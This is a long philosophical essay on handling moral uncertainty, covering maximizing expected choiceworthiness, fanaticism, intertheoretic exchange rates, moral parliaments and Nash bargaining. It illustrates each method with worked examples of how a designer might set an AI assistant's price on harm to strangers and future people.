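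The argument can still fail. A high carbon price might encourage nuclear power, which could help weapons spread, or accompany attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which carry their own catastrophic risks. Aggressive emissions cuts would cost between 3% and 11% of world output by 2100, and governments might do more to prevent extinction by spending that money on the risks from AI, nuclear war or biotechnology. If the loss of civilisation were infinitely bad, a policy that reduced its probability by 1% would have the same infinite expected value as one that reduced it by 50%. If Harman is right that moral credences are irrelevant, governments should do what the true morality requires.

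The most damaging of these objections seems to be that the money could be better spent elsewhere. Once a view about extinction dominates the calculation, it favours whatever reduces the risk of extinction most, which may not be a high carbon price. An assistant that followed the argument would price a tonne of carbon almost entirely by its effect on the chance of extinction, which nobody can estimate well.

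### Fanaticism

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates the problem with a choice between two options. The agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which the first option is worth 10 and the second 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, on which they are worth 5 and 1,000,000. Their expected values are about 10 and 15, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) requires the second option, even though the agent is almost certain that it is worse. Infinite values create a further problem. If an agent has some credence in a theory on which a lie is infinitely wrong, and some in another on which the same lie is infinitely right, the lie's expected value is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks MEC".

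Their main reply is that ordinary decision theory has the same problem. A mugger who promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet can exploit anyone who maximises expected value, because the promise has some tiny chance of being true. Whatever solves the problem for empirical uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty as well.

Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. One is to put a ceiling on value, but total utilitarianism has no ceiling, and an agent can exclude it only by giving it zero credence. The agent could instead apply a function that levels off, so that no option scores above 100. The moderate choice in Baker's example then scores higher, by about 10 to 5. But the function also treats stakes of 100,000 and 10,000 as the same, so the agent favors a theory with a credence of 0.51 over one with a credence of 0.49, even when ten times as much is at stake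 in the second.

Another solution is to ignore possibilities that one knows to be false, such as the mugger's story. Baker replies that nobody knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false. One example is an amplified theory, which recommends the same actions as an ordinary theory for the same reasons, but multiplies the stakes. Suppose a designer gives 99.9% credence to View B and 0.1% to a version of View A on which everything matters 1,000 times as much. Going ahead scores +60 on View B and about −92,000 on the amplified view. The weighted average is about −32, so the assistant refuses. Little except intuition counts against the amplified view, since it explains everything that the ordinary one does. Measuring both views in present dollars rules it out, because a dollar to the user then has the same value on every view, but that scale is the designer's choice and doesn't follow from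 MEC.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd give what may be the best defence of MEC here: avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks of its own. They cite work showing that a decision theory that avoids it must either recommend passing up arbitrarily large gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or reject transitivity, the principle that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This may persuade a philosopher to accept some strange verdicts, but it is less reassuring for a developer whose assistant would act on those verdicts many times a day.

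### Whose values go into the formula?

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this kind of domination "swamping" and thinks it comes from taking the numbers directly from moral theories. Decision theory normally works with what an agent wants. Makins therefore replaces each theory's figure with the agent's own:

ED(A) = Σ d(A | Tⱼ) × P(Tⱼ)

Here P(Tⱼ) is the agent's credence in theory Tⱼ, and d(A | Tⱼ) is how much the agent would want option A if the theory were true, given everything else they care about. Someone who supposes that an extreme theory is true may still be moved less than it demands. The rule remains sensitive to stakes, but a theory can outweigh all the others only if the agent would care that much if it were true. The rule also works for moral views that don't assign numbers to options, such as the Ten Commandments.

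Makins's rule is difficult to apply to an assistant because somebody has to supply the desires. In the two-view example, suppose a designer would count going ahead as a loss of only $50, instead of $92, if View A were true. The average is then +$5, and the assistant goes ahead because the designer cares less about being moral, even though the facts and credences are the same. Makins accepts that people can be rational in this sense and still deserve moral criticism. But an externality weight is meant to count harm that the user has little reason to care about, and a rule that lets indifference lower the weight partly defeats that purpose. The rule is more useful for describing what developers do when they cap the influence of extreme views. The cap expresses how far a developer is willing to go in following such views, and the developer can state and defend it as such.

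### Room for less than the best

Unless options tie, MEC permits only one. Many people think morality can leave more than one option open. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and someone could stop it by putting their legs in its path, common sense allows them to make the sacrifice or not. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that MEC removes this freedom from anyone with the slightest moral uncertainty, even if they are confident that common sense is right.

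MacAskill and Ord would reply that choiceworthiness covers all of a person's reasons, including self-interest. They discuss Peter Singer's argument that refusing to give to the poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. By their rough estimate, someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, while someone with less than 1% may be right to spend the money on themselves. Kaczmarek and Lloyd think this misses the point, since common sense lets people favour themselves but doesn't require them to.

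Their alternative gives every option a requiring strength, which measures how far the reasons for it make it obligatory, and a justifying strength, which measures how far they make it permissible. An option is acceptable if its average justifying strength is at least as great as the average requiring strength of every alternative. In the trolley case, saving five people has a requiring strength of 5. Refusing has a justifying strength of 10 on the common-sense view and 0.5 on Singer's. With equal credence in the two views, the average is 5.25, so either choice is acceptable. With eight people on the track, saving them has a requiring strength of 8, so refusing is no longer acceptable.

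The same method could give users some latitude. Suppose the designer of the assistant in the two-view example has 50% credence that users may count their own gains double when strangers would bear the cost. The justifying strength of going ahead is then $220 or $110, an average of $165. The requiring strength of refusing is only $126, so both going ahead and refusing are acceptable. The assistant could therefore do what the user asks, whereas MEC requires it to refuse. A credence of about 15% would be enough to permit this.

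Kaczmarek and Lloyd admit that small credences can dominate their rule too, and that the rule can become far too permissive. In one of their cases, a credence of 0.001 in a very strong justification makes an option acceptable even though the agent is certain that the requiring reasons count heavily against it. They reply that the rule still ranks such an option far below the alternative. An assistant could use this ranking as its default when the user has expressed no preference, but the ranking wouldn't prevent a user from getting the worse option by asking for it.

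## Can the stakes of rival moral views be put on one scale?

In the two-view example, averaging in present dollars priced the harm at $126, above the user's $110 gain, so the assistant refused. If the designer averages in year-100 dollars instead, with the same facts and credences, the assistant goes ahead.

The designer converts the user's gain by compounding it at each view's discount rate. The $110 gain becomes $545 at View A's 1.6% and $2,209 at View B's 3%, while the harm is $1,000 under both views. The table shows net harm, so the assistant refuses when the average is positive.

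| Unit | Net harm on View A | Net harm on View B | Average | Decision | Implied price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present dollars | +$92 | −$60 | +$16 | Refuse | $126 |
| Dollars of year 100 | +$455 | −$1,209 | −$377 | Go ahead | $80 |

The implied price is the gain at which the average would be zero. In present dollars, it is the arithmetic mean of the two views' prices, $202 and $50. In dollars of year 100, it is their harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Switching from present dollars to year-100 dollars raises the credence in View A needed for refusal from about 40% to 73%.

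### The missing exchange rate

Neither calculation contains a mistake. For someone who is certain of View A, a net harm of $92 today and one of $455 in year 100 are the same harm in different units. MacAskill and colleagues explain why a moral view's numbers don't determine which units to use. The numbers represent how the view ranks options, including gambles. If option Y is exactly halfway in value between X and Z, then Y for certain is as good as an even chance of X or Z. Such rankings determine the relative sizes of differences in value within one view, but not their absolute sizes. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by the same positive amount, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every recommendation unchanged.

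MEC adds up numbers from different views, so it needs an exchange rate between them. This rate, k, is the amount by which the designer multiplies View B's present-dollar figures before averaging them with View A's. Using present dollars sets k at 1. Using year-100 dollars multiplies View A's figures by about 5 and View B's by about 20, so k is about 4. With equal credences, the assistant refuses if k is below 1.53 and goes ahead if it is higher.

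Uncertainty about facts doesn't raise this problem in the same way. Suppose the designer is sure of δ and η but unsure how fast the economy will grow. An extra dollar today adds the same welfare whichever forecast is right, since today's incomes don't depend on future growth. But a dollar in year 100 adds more welfare if growth has been slow, because people are then poorer. Averaging in year-100 dollars would mix units of different value, so the designer should average in present dollars or in welfare. The designer can choose between units this way by relying on the moral view that supplies δ and η, but has no single view to rely on when δ itself is in doubt.

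If the economists' answers are ethical positions, Weitzman's falling discount rate also depends on the unit used to average them. With experts at 1% and 7%, averaging in present dollars values $1,000 in 50 years at $318, an effective rate of 2.3%. Averaging in dollars of year 50 lowers the value to $58 and raises the effective rate to 5.7%. Over longer periods, the rate then rises towards 7% instead of falling towards 1%.

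### Is the geometric mean neutral?

The geometric mean of $202 and $50 is $100, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. It looks like a fair compromise because it comes out the same in either unit and equals the price at 2.3%, the average of the two discount rates.

With equal credences, MEC recommends exactly the geometric mean if the designer measures both views in year-50 dollars, so the geometric mean corresponds to one exchange rate, with k at about 2. With unequal credences, the k that reproduces the geometric mean shifts slightly, for example to 2.15 at 90% credence in View B. This is odd, because becoming more confident in a view shouldn't change how much is at stake if the view is true.

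With geometric means, the total also depends on whether harms are priced separately or together. Suppose an action causes $1,000 of harm today and another $1,000 in year 100. Pricing the harms separately gives $1,000 and $100, or $1,100 in total. Pricing them together gives $1,123, the geometric mean of the two views' totals, $1,202 and $1,050. The assistant could therefore change the price of an action by dividing it into parts. Any fixed value of k avoids this problem.

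The geometric mean's worst problem is that a single view can reduce the weight of a harm to zero. If the designer has even 1% credence in a view that gives future people no weight, the assistant ignores harm to them completely. The geometric mean gives the same answer whichever unit is used, but that advantage doesn't justify letting one improbable view decide the result.

### Whose income is the reference?

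Equity weights require a similar choice, this time of a reference person. Suppose the user has $50,000 a year, a stranger has $5,000, and η is 1. With the user as the reference, the user's dollars have a weight of 1 and the stranger's have a weight of 10. With the stranger as the reference, the weights are 0.1 and 1. The stranger's dollar counts ten times as much in both cases, so the reference makes no difference if the designer weights both the gain and the harm. But if the designer compares a price calculated with the stranger as the reference to the user's unweighted dollars, the tenfold weight disappears.

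If η is uncertain, the reference matters even when the designer weights both sides. The table assumes equal credence in η = 1 and η = 2.

| Reference person | What is averaged | η = 1 | η = 2 | Average | Implied weight on the stranger's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Value of the stranger's dollar | 10 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Stranger | Value of the user's dollar | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 18 |

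An action that gains the user $30 and costs the stranger $1 is wrong on the first calculation and acceptable on the second. The geometric mean would give a weight of about 32.

The reference also determines how much influence an extreme view has. A 1% credence in an η of 3, with the rest in an η of 1, nearly doubles the stranger's weight when the user is the reference, but only raises it from 10 to 10.1 when the stranger is the reference.

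Making each user the reference leads to inconsistent decisions. In the $30 case, the assistant refuses because the stranger's $1 loss counts as $55. Now suppose the poorer person is the user and wants to gain $1 at a cost of $30 to the richer one. With the poorer person as the reference, the richer person's dollars have an average weight of 0.055, so the $30 loss counts as $1.65 and the assistant refuses again. It has rejected both a change and its reverse. Using one reference income for all users would prevent this, though someone would still have to choose it.

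Averaging welfare instead of dollars doesn't avoid the choice of a reference person. The welfare from an extra unit of income, c^(−η), equals 1 when income c is 1, whatever η is, so the reference person is whoever has an income of one unit. The designer's choice of unit shouldn't affect a moral conclusion, but here it changes the weight on the stranger's dollar. If incomes are entered in dollars, the reference person lives on $1 a year and the implied weight is about 10. The weight rises to 12 if incomes are in thousands of dollars and to 96 if they are in millions.

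Utility scales with different values of η, which sets how quickly the welfare from an extra dollar falls as income rises, can't be compared because they measure different things. When income doubles, the welfare from an extra dollar halves if η is 1 and falls to a quarter if η is 2. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) quotes a similar objection from the philosopher John Broome to averaging total and average utilitarianism. The first is measured in wellbeing and the second in wellbeing per person, so Broome compares averaging them to averaging a distance and a speed.

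### Judgements that both views share

If two views agree about the value of something, the designer could use that value as the common unit. The philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli made suggestions of this kind. Sepielli's precise rule is that if two views assign the same ratio to two differences in value, the designer should treat each difference as the same size on both views.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the rule contradicts itself by giving different exchange rates for the same two views. They compare utilitarianism with a view that gives extra weight to people who are worse off by counting the square root of a person's years of life. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. On both views, saving two such people is twice as good as saving one. Saving one adds 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the other, so the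 exchange rate is 9. If Annie and Betty are 64, saving one still adds 9 on the utilitarian view but about 0.54 on the other, so the exchange rate is about 17, which the book rounds to 18. Sepielli later gave up the rule because of this objection.

Discount rates lead to the same contradiction. Views A and B both imply that helping two people today is twice as good as helping one, so the rule equates the value of present welfare on the two views and sets k at 1. But both views also imply that helping two people in year 100 is twice as good as helping one person then, and applying the rule to those people sets k at 4.

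*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) relies more on the content of the views to compare their stakes, including the principles that explain their verdicts. Someone who is sure that pleasure is valuable, but unsure whether beauty is too, can reasonably assume that pleasure has the same value either way. Riedener asks what could make this true. If only pleasure is valuable, it is unclear why there should be any fact about how valuable it would have been had beauty mattered too. MacAskill and colleagues raise a related difficulty. A person might be unsure among three theories. The first values pleasure and knowledge equally, the second values knowledge and beauty equally, and the third values a unit of beauty twice as much as a unit of pleasure. No single set of values for pleasure, knowledge and beauty fits all three. Tarsney answers that the person then needs some belief that explains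 why the value of one of these goods changes from theory to theory.

Looking for the explanation does help with δ. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie gives extra weight to her family and friends, and then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She may have concluded either that family ties add no moral value, so her relatives matter less than she thought, or that she should treat everyone as family, so strangers matter more. Both conclusions lead to the same choices when she is certain of them, but the stakes are higher on the second.

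A designer can think about View B in a similar way. View B might hold that people's claims weaken as they become more distant in time, so that present people have an ordinary claim and future people have a reduced one. Present welfare then counts the same on both views, k is 1, and the price of the harm is $126. Or it might hold, as Kenneth Arrow thought, that people may give priority to those close to them, so that people in year 100 have the ordinary claim and present people have something extra. Welfare in year 100 then counts the same on both views, k is 4, and the price is $80. The choice between present and future dollars is therefore partly a moral one, because it depends on why someone might hold View B.

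### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues think such differences in stakes are real. They compare choiceworthiness with mass. On one account of mass, the basic facts are relations, such as one object being heavier than another, and doubling the mass of everything would change nothing. On the account they prefer, each object has its own amount of mass, so the doubled world would be different. If options have amounts of choiceworthiness in the same way, every moral view can be measured on one universal scale, and an amplified version of a theory would be a different theory from the original.

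This would explain what an exchange rate means, but it doesn't give its value. The book advises spreading credence over versions of a view with different stakes, based on intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. Suppose the designer thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The average price is $93 if View A's stakes are certain and View B's are in doubt, and $108 if it is the other way around. A designer who is unsure of the exchange rate must therefore also decide which view's stakes are uncertain.

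Riedener doubts that views have absolute stakes. Two people could agree on every ranking and every ratio, but one might feel proportionally more strongly about everything. Riedener thinks the one with stronger feelings is simply more emotional, and that neither has made a moral mistake. That seems right when two views differ only in scale. But Sophie's two conclusions also differ in their reasons, which give her some basis for comparing the stakes, though not precisely.

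### Giving each view an equal say

If no exchange rate exists, a designer might try to give every view the same influence per unit of credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every view. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours views that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose someone has 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% in a utilitarian view whose scale runs from ten billion people in agony to ten billion lives saved. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible options, lying to save one's family from a murderer becomes as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so the 1% credence is enough to forbid it.

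They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a view's numbers from their mean. The designer divides each view's numbers by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, before applying MEC. One argument for this is that a view on which all options are equally good has no influence on the choice, and a view has more influence the further its numbers lie from such indifference. The standard deviation measures that distance. Another argument is that a slight increase in credence should improve the expected result by the same amount whichever view it goes to, measured on that view's normalised scale, and only equalising the variance achieves this.

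When an assistant can only go ahead or refuse, variance normalisation scores the better option +1 and the worse one −1 on each view, no matter how far apart they were. It therefore recommends whichever option has more credence behind it. Its answer is the same in present dollars and in dollars of year 100, but only because it ignores the size of the stakes. If the user's gain were only $60, going ahead would do $142 of net harm on View A and bring a net benefit of $10 on View B. If the designer has 55% credence in View B, MEC recommends refusing in either unit, while variance normalisation recommends going ahead.

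With a third option, the size of the stakes affects the result again to some extent, but in a strange way. In the example of the $110 gain, again with 55% credence in View B, the assistant goes ahead when it has two options. Suppose it can also spend $500 of the user's money to prevent $2,480 of harm in year 100, which roughly breaks even on View A and loses $377 on View B. That large loss increases the spread of View B's values, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the $60 advantage that going ahead has on View B. The assistant now refuses to go ahead, even though it doesn't take the new option either.

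MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that an unchosen option can change the result when the rule is applied only to the available options. They tentatively accept this, partly because nobody could calculate the variance over every conceivable option. They also recommend the rule only for views that can't be compared, since equalising the spread distorts views that can be compared. For example, one form of utilitarianism might count only humans, while another also counts animals. Human welfare plausibly has the same value on both views, but equalising their overall stakes would make it count for less on the second because that view also counts animals.

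### Reading the exchange rate from decisions

Riedener starts from what would be better for someone who is unsure which moral view is right, and works back to the exchange rate. The argument requires this person's overall ranking, and the ranking on each moral view, to satisfy four conditions introduced by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- The person can compare any two options.
- If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.
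- If X is better than Y, a gamble on X is better than an otherwise identical gamble on Y.
- If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Riedener adds a Pareto condition for options that the person compares with the same credences. If X and Y are equally good on every view to which the person gives some credence, they are equally good overall. If X is at least as good on all of those views and better on at least one, X is better overall.

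Riedener proves from these conditions that the overall ranking must follow a credence-weighted sum of numbers representing the separate views. The overall ranking also fixes the exchange rates between those numbers. John Harsanyi used a similar theorem, with people's welfare in place of moral views, to argue for utilitarianism.

In the two-view example, suppose a designer with equal credences judges that a gain of $100 would balance the harm. This implies a k of about 2. If the designer's credence in View B rises to 70%, the balancing gain must fall to $76. A designer who thinks the right figure at 70% is $95, the average in present dollars, has made two inconsistent judgements. Designers can therefore use the axioms to find inconsistencies, but they have to supply the first judgement themselves. The axioms also rule out aversion to moral risk, which Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defended.

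MacAskill and colleagues think a similar proposal by Ross gets the explanation backwards. In one example, Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending her money and 20% in Singer's demanding view about giving to the poor. It seems that she should give, but only because people already have a sense of how much more is at stake on Singer's view. Riedener replies that cardinal comparisons between moral views have no settled meaning until someone defines one, and that the ranking of options under uncertainty provides a usable definition. Riedener looks to norms about what people should believe to explain what makes one such ranking correct.

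Some of these rankings are hard to doubt. Suppose someone has 99% credence that all welfare matters and 1% that only human welfare does. Riedener says that, given these credences, letting a million animals live in agony would clearly be worse than letting one person suffer a hangnail. If so, at least some comparisons between moral views are possible. But such cases rule out only extreme exchange rates, and the designer in the two-view example has to choose between 1 and 4.

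### One parameter or a whole theory

Views that differ in one parameter should be easier to compare than whole theories. MacAskill and colleagues find comparisons most convincing when two views differ on a single issue, because the stakes can be assumed equal on everything else. Katzke disputes even this in *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law*, an essay for a Yale philosophy course. The essay discusses total utilitarianism and a version of it that ignores only Richard Nixon's welfare. It seems obvious that Barack Obama's welfare has the same value on both views. But Katzke argues that if moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the two views rely on different principles to explain why Obama's welfare matters, so nobody is entitled to assume that it matters equally. That seems too strong, since the exception for Nixon gives no reason to revise the value of anyone else's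 welfare. Views that differ in δ are difficult to compare for another reason. They differ about every pair of dates, so "everything else" doesn't single out one date at which to match them.

Even so, matching two views at the wrong date usually distorts the result less than mismatching whole theories. MacAskill and colleagues cite Brian Hedden's calculation for a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If one unit of total wellbeing counts as much as one unit of average wellbeing, MEC favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. Matching the two theories in an imaginary world with a vast population would instead make the average view dominate almost every real decision. By comparison, moving the reference date in the two-view example from today to year 100 only lowers the price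 from $126 to $80.

The gap widens for more distant harm. With equal credence in Views A and B, the price of $1 million of harm in 400 years is $834 if the views are compared in present dollars and $12 if they are compared in dollars of year 400. Raising the credence in View A from 10% to 90% changes the present-dollar price by a factor of about nine, while switching units changes the price by a factor of nearly 70. For such distant harm, a developer's choice of exchange rate between the views can matter more than their confidence in either one.

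## What would a moral parliament or a bargain between moral views choose?

People with different values often settle a dispute by bargaining or voting, without working out how much is at stake for each of them. If a designer could handle rival moral views the same way, the assistant might not need the exchange rate that MEC requires.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea of a moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested. Someone who is morally uncertain imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. MacAskill and colleagues let a view cover a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, rather than a complete moral theory, so a value of δ can have delegates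 too.

### Why a majority would make concessions

Under majority rule, a party with 51 of the 100 delegates could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Twenty delegates can then give their preferred option a 20% chance of winning, so the other eighty have a reason to offer them something for their votes.

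The drawback is that the lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would eventually notice, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence that pigs matter but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10% that all animals matter, which favours the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a rule against eating pork, which permits either of the other dishes. The view she finds most credible recommends the pie, while the linguine is the dish most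 likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegates strongly object to it.

They can only say "probably" because they don't model the negotiation. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of the idea, noted that nobody had defined how to set the agenda or how to stop the delegates from blackmailing each other.

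### From one action to a standing price

In the two-view example, the delegates have nothing to negotiate over if they vote on a single action. If 55 of the 100 delegates represent View B, the assistant goes ahead, however strongly the other 45 object. The delegates have more to negotiate over if they set a policy for many actions at once.

Suppose every action causes $1,000 of harm in 100 years, and users' gains are spread evenly from $0 to $300. The delegates choose a single threshold p for all actions, and the assistant goes ahead whenever the user's gain is above p. View A's delegates want a threshold of $202, and View B's want $50.

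If p is below a view's own price pᵢ, the assistant goes ahead with some actions that it should refuse on that view, namely those with gains between p and pᵢ. These make up (pᵢ − p)/300 of all actions, and their average net harm is (pᵢ − p)/2. If p is too high, the assistant wrongly refuses some actions, and the calculation is the same. Either way,

average loss per action = (p − pᵢ)²/600

A coin toss between prices of $202 and $50 gives each side its own price half the time and a loss of $39 the other half, an average loss of about $19 per action. A fixed price of $126 costs each side only about $10 per action, so both sides should accept it. The fixed price costs less because the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so a price that is off by $76 causes a quarter of the loss of one that is off by $152.

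Even a large majority can gain from a deal. With 70 delegates for View B and 30 for View A, the lottery would cost View B's delegates about $12 per action, and they would accept any price up to $133 to avoid it. View A's delegates would accept any price above $75. Proportional chances voting doesn't determine which price between $75 and $133 they would agree on.

### Multiplying the gains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargains between people. It needs a fallback, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. Among the options that are at least as good as the fallback on every view, it selects the one with the highest value of

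Π [CWᵢ(option) − CWᵢ(fallback)]^C(Tᵢ)

So each view's gain over the fallback is raised to the power of the credence in that view, and the results are multiplied together.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, also use Nash's formula, but with equal powers. Nash derived that version from four conditions:

- Rescaling a bargainer's numbers doesn't change the result.
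- No other available option is better for one bargainer and at least as good for all the others.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have won changes nothing.

With equal credences and the coin toss as the fallback, the Nash price is $126, where each view gains about $10 per action. This price is the same in any unit. Switching to year-100 dollars multiplies the product of the views' gains by the same factor at every price, so $126 still gives the largest product. With MEC, the same switch lowered the price to $80.

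At 70% credence in View B, with a lottery weighted by credence as the fallback, the Nash price is $95. This matches MEC's price in present dollars, since both are the credence-weighted average of $202 and $50. The match depends on users' gains being evenly spread. If the frequency of gains instead falls linearly to zero at $300, the Nash price at equal credences drops to about $115, while MEC's price in present dollars stays at $126.

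### The fallback replaces the exchange rate

Imaginary delegates who fail to agree have no default outcome like the one in a failed house sale, where the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several possible fallbacks, including a lottery weighted by credence, the worst available result for each view, and doing nothing. The table applies these fallbacks to the standing price, with equal credences.

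| Fallback | Loss per action on View A | Loss per action on View B | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between $202 and $50 | $19 | $19 | $126 |
| No price on harm | $68 | $4 | $64 |
| Refuse every action | $16 | $104 | $177 |
| Each view's worst price between $0 and $300 | $68 | $104 | $140 |

If no price applies until the delegates agree, View B's delegates can hold out for a price near their own, because failing to agree would cost only $4 per action on their view. View A's delegates have much more to lose, so they have to accept a price of $64. If the assistant instead refuses every action until there is a deal, View B's delegates are the ones under pressure to compromise.

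Bargaining removes the need to compare stakes across views, but the designer has to choose a fallback instead, and that choice can matter even more than the choice of exchange rate did. With equal credences, a designer would have to multiply View B's present-dollar figures by about 9.6 to get $64 from MEC, and by about 0.19 to get $177. Choosing between present dollars and dollars of year 100 only meant choosing between multipliers of 1 and 4.

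A badly chosen fallback also gives some views' delegates a veto. If the fallback is no pricing, View B's delegates lose from any price above about $100, so the assistant can never charge more than that, however small the designer's credence in View B. At 90% credence in View A, the Nash price is $88, while MEC's is $187. A 1% credence in a view that gives future people no weight would hold the price at zero. More generally, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that a view with little credence can win if the fallback is far worse for the dominant view and only slightly worse for its rival.

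The fourth fallback has a different fault, which is that it lets an option affect the price even when both views prefer another option. Both views prefer $202 to $300, but including $300 as View B's worst case helps raise the price. If the list includes only prices from $50 to $202, the Nash price returns to $126. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point with a grant-maker who receives a fourth application, for migraine research that involves injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. It is worse than another application on both of the grant-maker's views, so it shouldn't affect the choice among the first three. They recommend ignoring such options when setting the fallback.

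The coin toss seems the least objectionable of the four options. It uses only the credences and each view's preferred price, whereas "no price" and "refuse everything" each favour one side before the bargaining starts. But an assistant will ignore harm unless someone programs it to count harm, so a developer could reasonably say that "no price" is what would happen without an agreement.

Another approach drops fallbacks and looks for a common scale. In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, a paper about two parties who must agree on one policy, Echenique and Núñez (2026) write that "any theory of compromise requires interpersonal utility comparisons." They score a policy for each party by the share of all possible policies that the party finds worse, then choose the policy whose lower score is highest. For standing prices from $0 to $300, this method gives $135, but it gives $125 if the list stops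 at $250, so the answer depends on which prices the designer lists.

### Conceding on time to win on inequality

Bargaining becomes more useful when the delegates have several issues to settle. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and separately whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, but gives far more weight to the choice about extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless, but gives far more weight to not killing. If Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, she follows each view on the issue to which it gives more weight.

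An assistant's moral parameters allow similar trades. Suppose one view has a low δ and a low η, and its supporters care mainly about people in the distant future. Another has a high η, and its supporters care mainly about poor people alive today. Supporters of the second view want large equity weights but little weight on distant harm, because they expect later people to be richer. The scores below are invented, and each view has its own scale.

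| Decision | Future-focused view | Equality-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| High price on distant harm | 10 | 0 |
| Low price on distant harm | 0 | 2 |
| Large equity weights | 0 | 10 |
| No equity weights | 2 | 0 |

If a coin toss settles each issue separately, each view can expect a score of 6. If the equality-focused delegates concede on time in exchange for the future-focused delegates conceding on inequality, each view scores 10. The assistant then gives heavy weight to harm in the distant future and uses large equity weights, a combination that neither view recommends.

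Such a trade only works if the views disagree about which issue matters more. Suppose the delegates for View A and View B also had to set a price on $1,000 of harm 150 years away, and that this price applied to as many actions as the first, with the same spread of gains. Their preferred prices would be $91 and $11, and a coin toss between them would cost each side about $5 per action, compared with $19 for the first price. The second issue is therefore less important to both sides in the same proportion, so they can't both gain by trading one issue for the other.

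### Who sets the agenda?

If Jenny makes her two choices separately, the two views can't trade one choice for the other. With two options, equal credences and each view's worst result as the fallback, the Nash solution is to flip a coin for each choice. She might then kill the one and give the money to the homeless, even though both views prefer the opposite pair of choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. MEC avoids it as long as the issues are independent on each view and the exchange rate stays fixed.

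The assistant has the same problem. At 55% credence in View B, delegates who vote on each action separately let the assistant act whenever the user gains more than $50. If they bargain over a standing price, with the weighted lottery as the fallback, they settle on $118. They would therefore allow the action that gains the user $110 if they voted on it alone, but not under the standing price.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agenda needn't be arbitrary. They propose that an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on at the time. Nobody can plan the rest of their life in one decision, but Jenny can easily settle both of her choices together, so she should. This rule is sensible for a person. For an assistant, the answer depends on whether the developer or the assistant is deciding. A developer can set prices for millions of future bookings, while an assistant handling one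 request may only be able to accept or refuse it. This is a reason for developers to do the bargaining when they design the assistant.

Voting can also produce cycles, as Ursula's swaps did when two of her three theories favoured each swap. In Newberry and Ord's example, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the result depends on which pair comes up for a vote. This can't happen with a single standing price, because on each view a price gets worse the further it is from that view's own figure. The middle delegate's price would therefore beat any other in a one-on-one vote. But cycles can return when the delegates vote on packages that include both time and inequality.

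Deciding everything at once would eliminate the cycles and missed trades, but Newberry and Ord concede that this would be intractably complex. They recommend convening the parliament when common sense suggests it, for choices with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, partly because of the small-worlds problem. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the comparison open.

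### Ignoring high stakes

Because bargaining doesn't compare stakes across views, a view gains no influence from assigning higher stakes to everything. An earlier example had 99.9% credence in View B and 0.1% in a version of View A on which everything matters 1,000 times as much. Under MEC, the assistant refuses. Under bargaining with the weighted lottery as the fallback, the Nash price is about $50, and the assistant goes ahead. Anyone who worries about fanaticism will probably prefer this answer.

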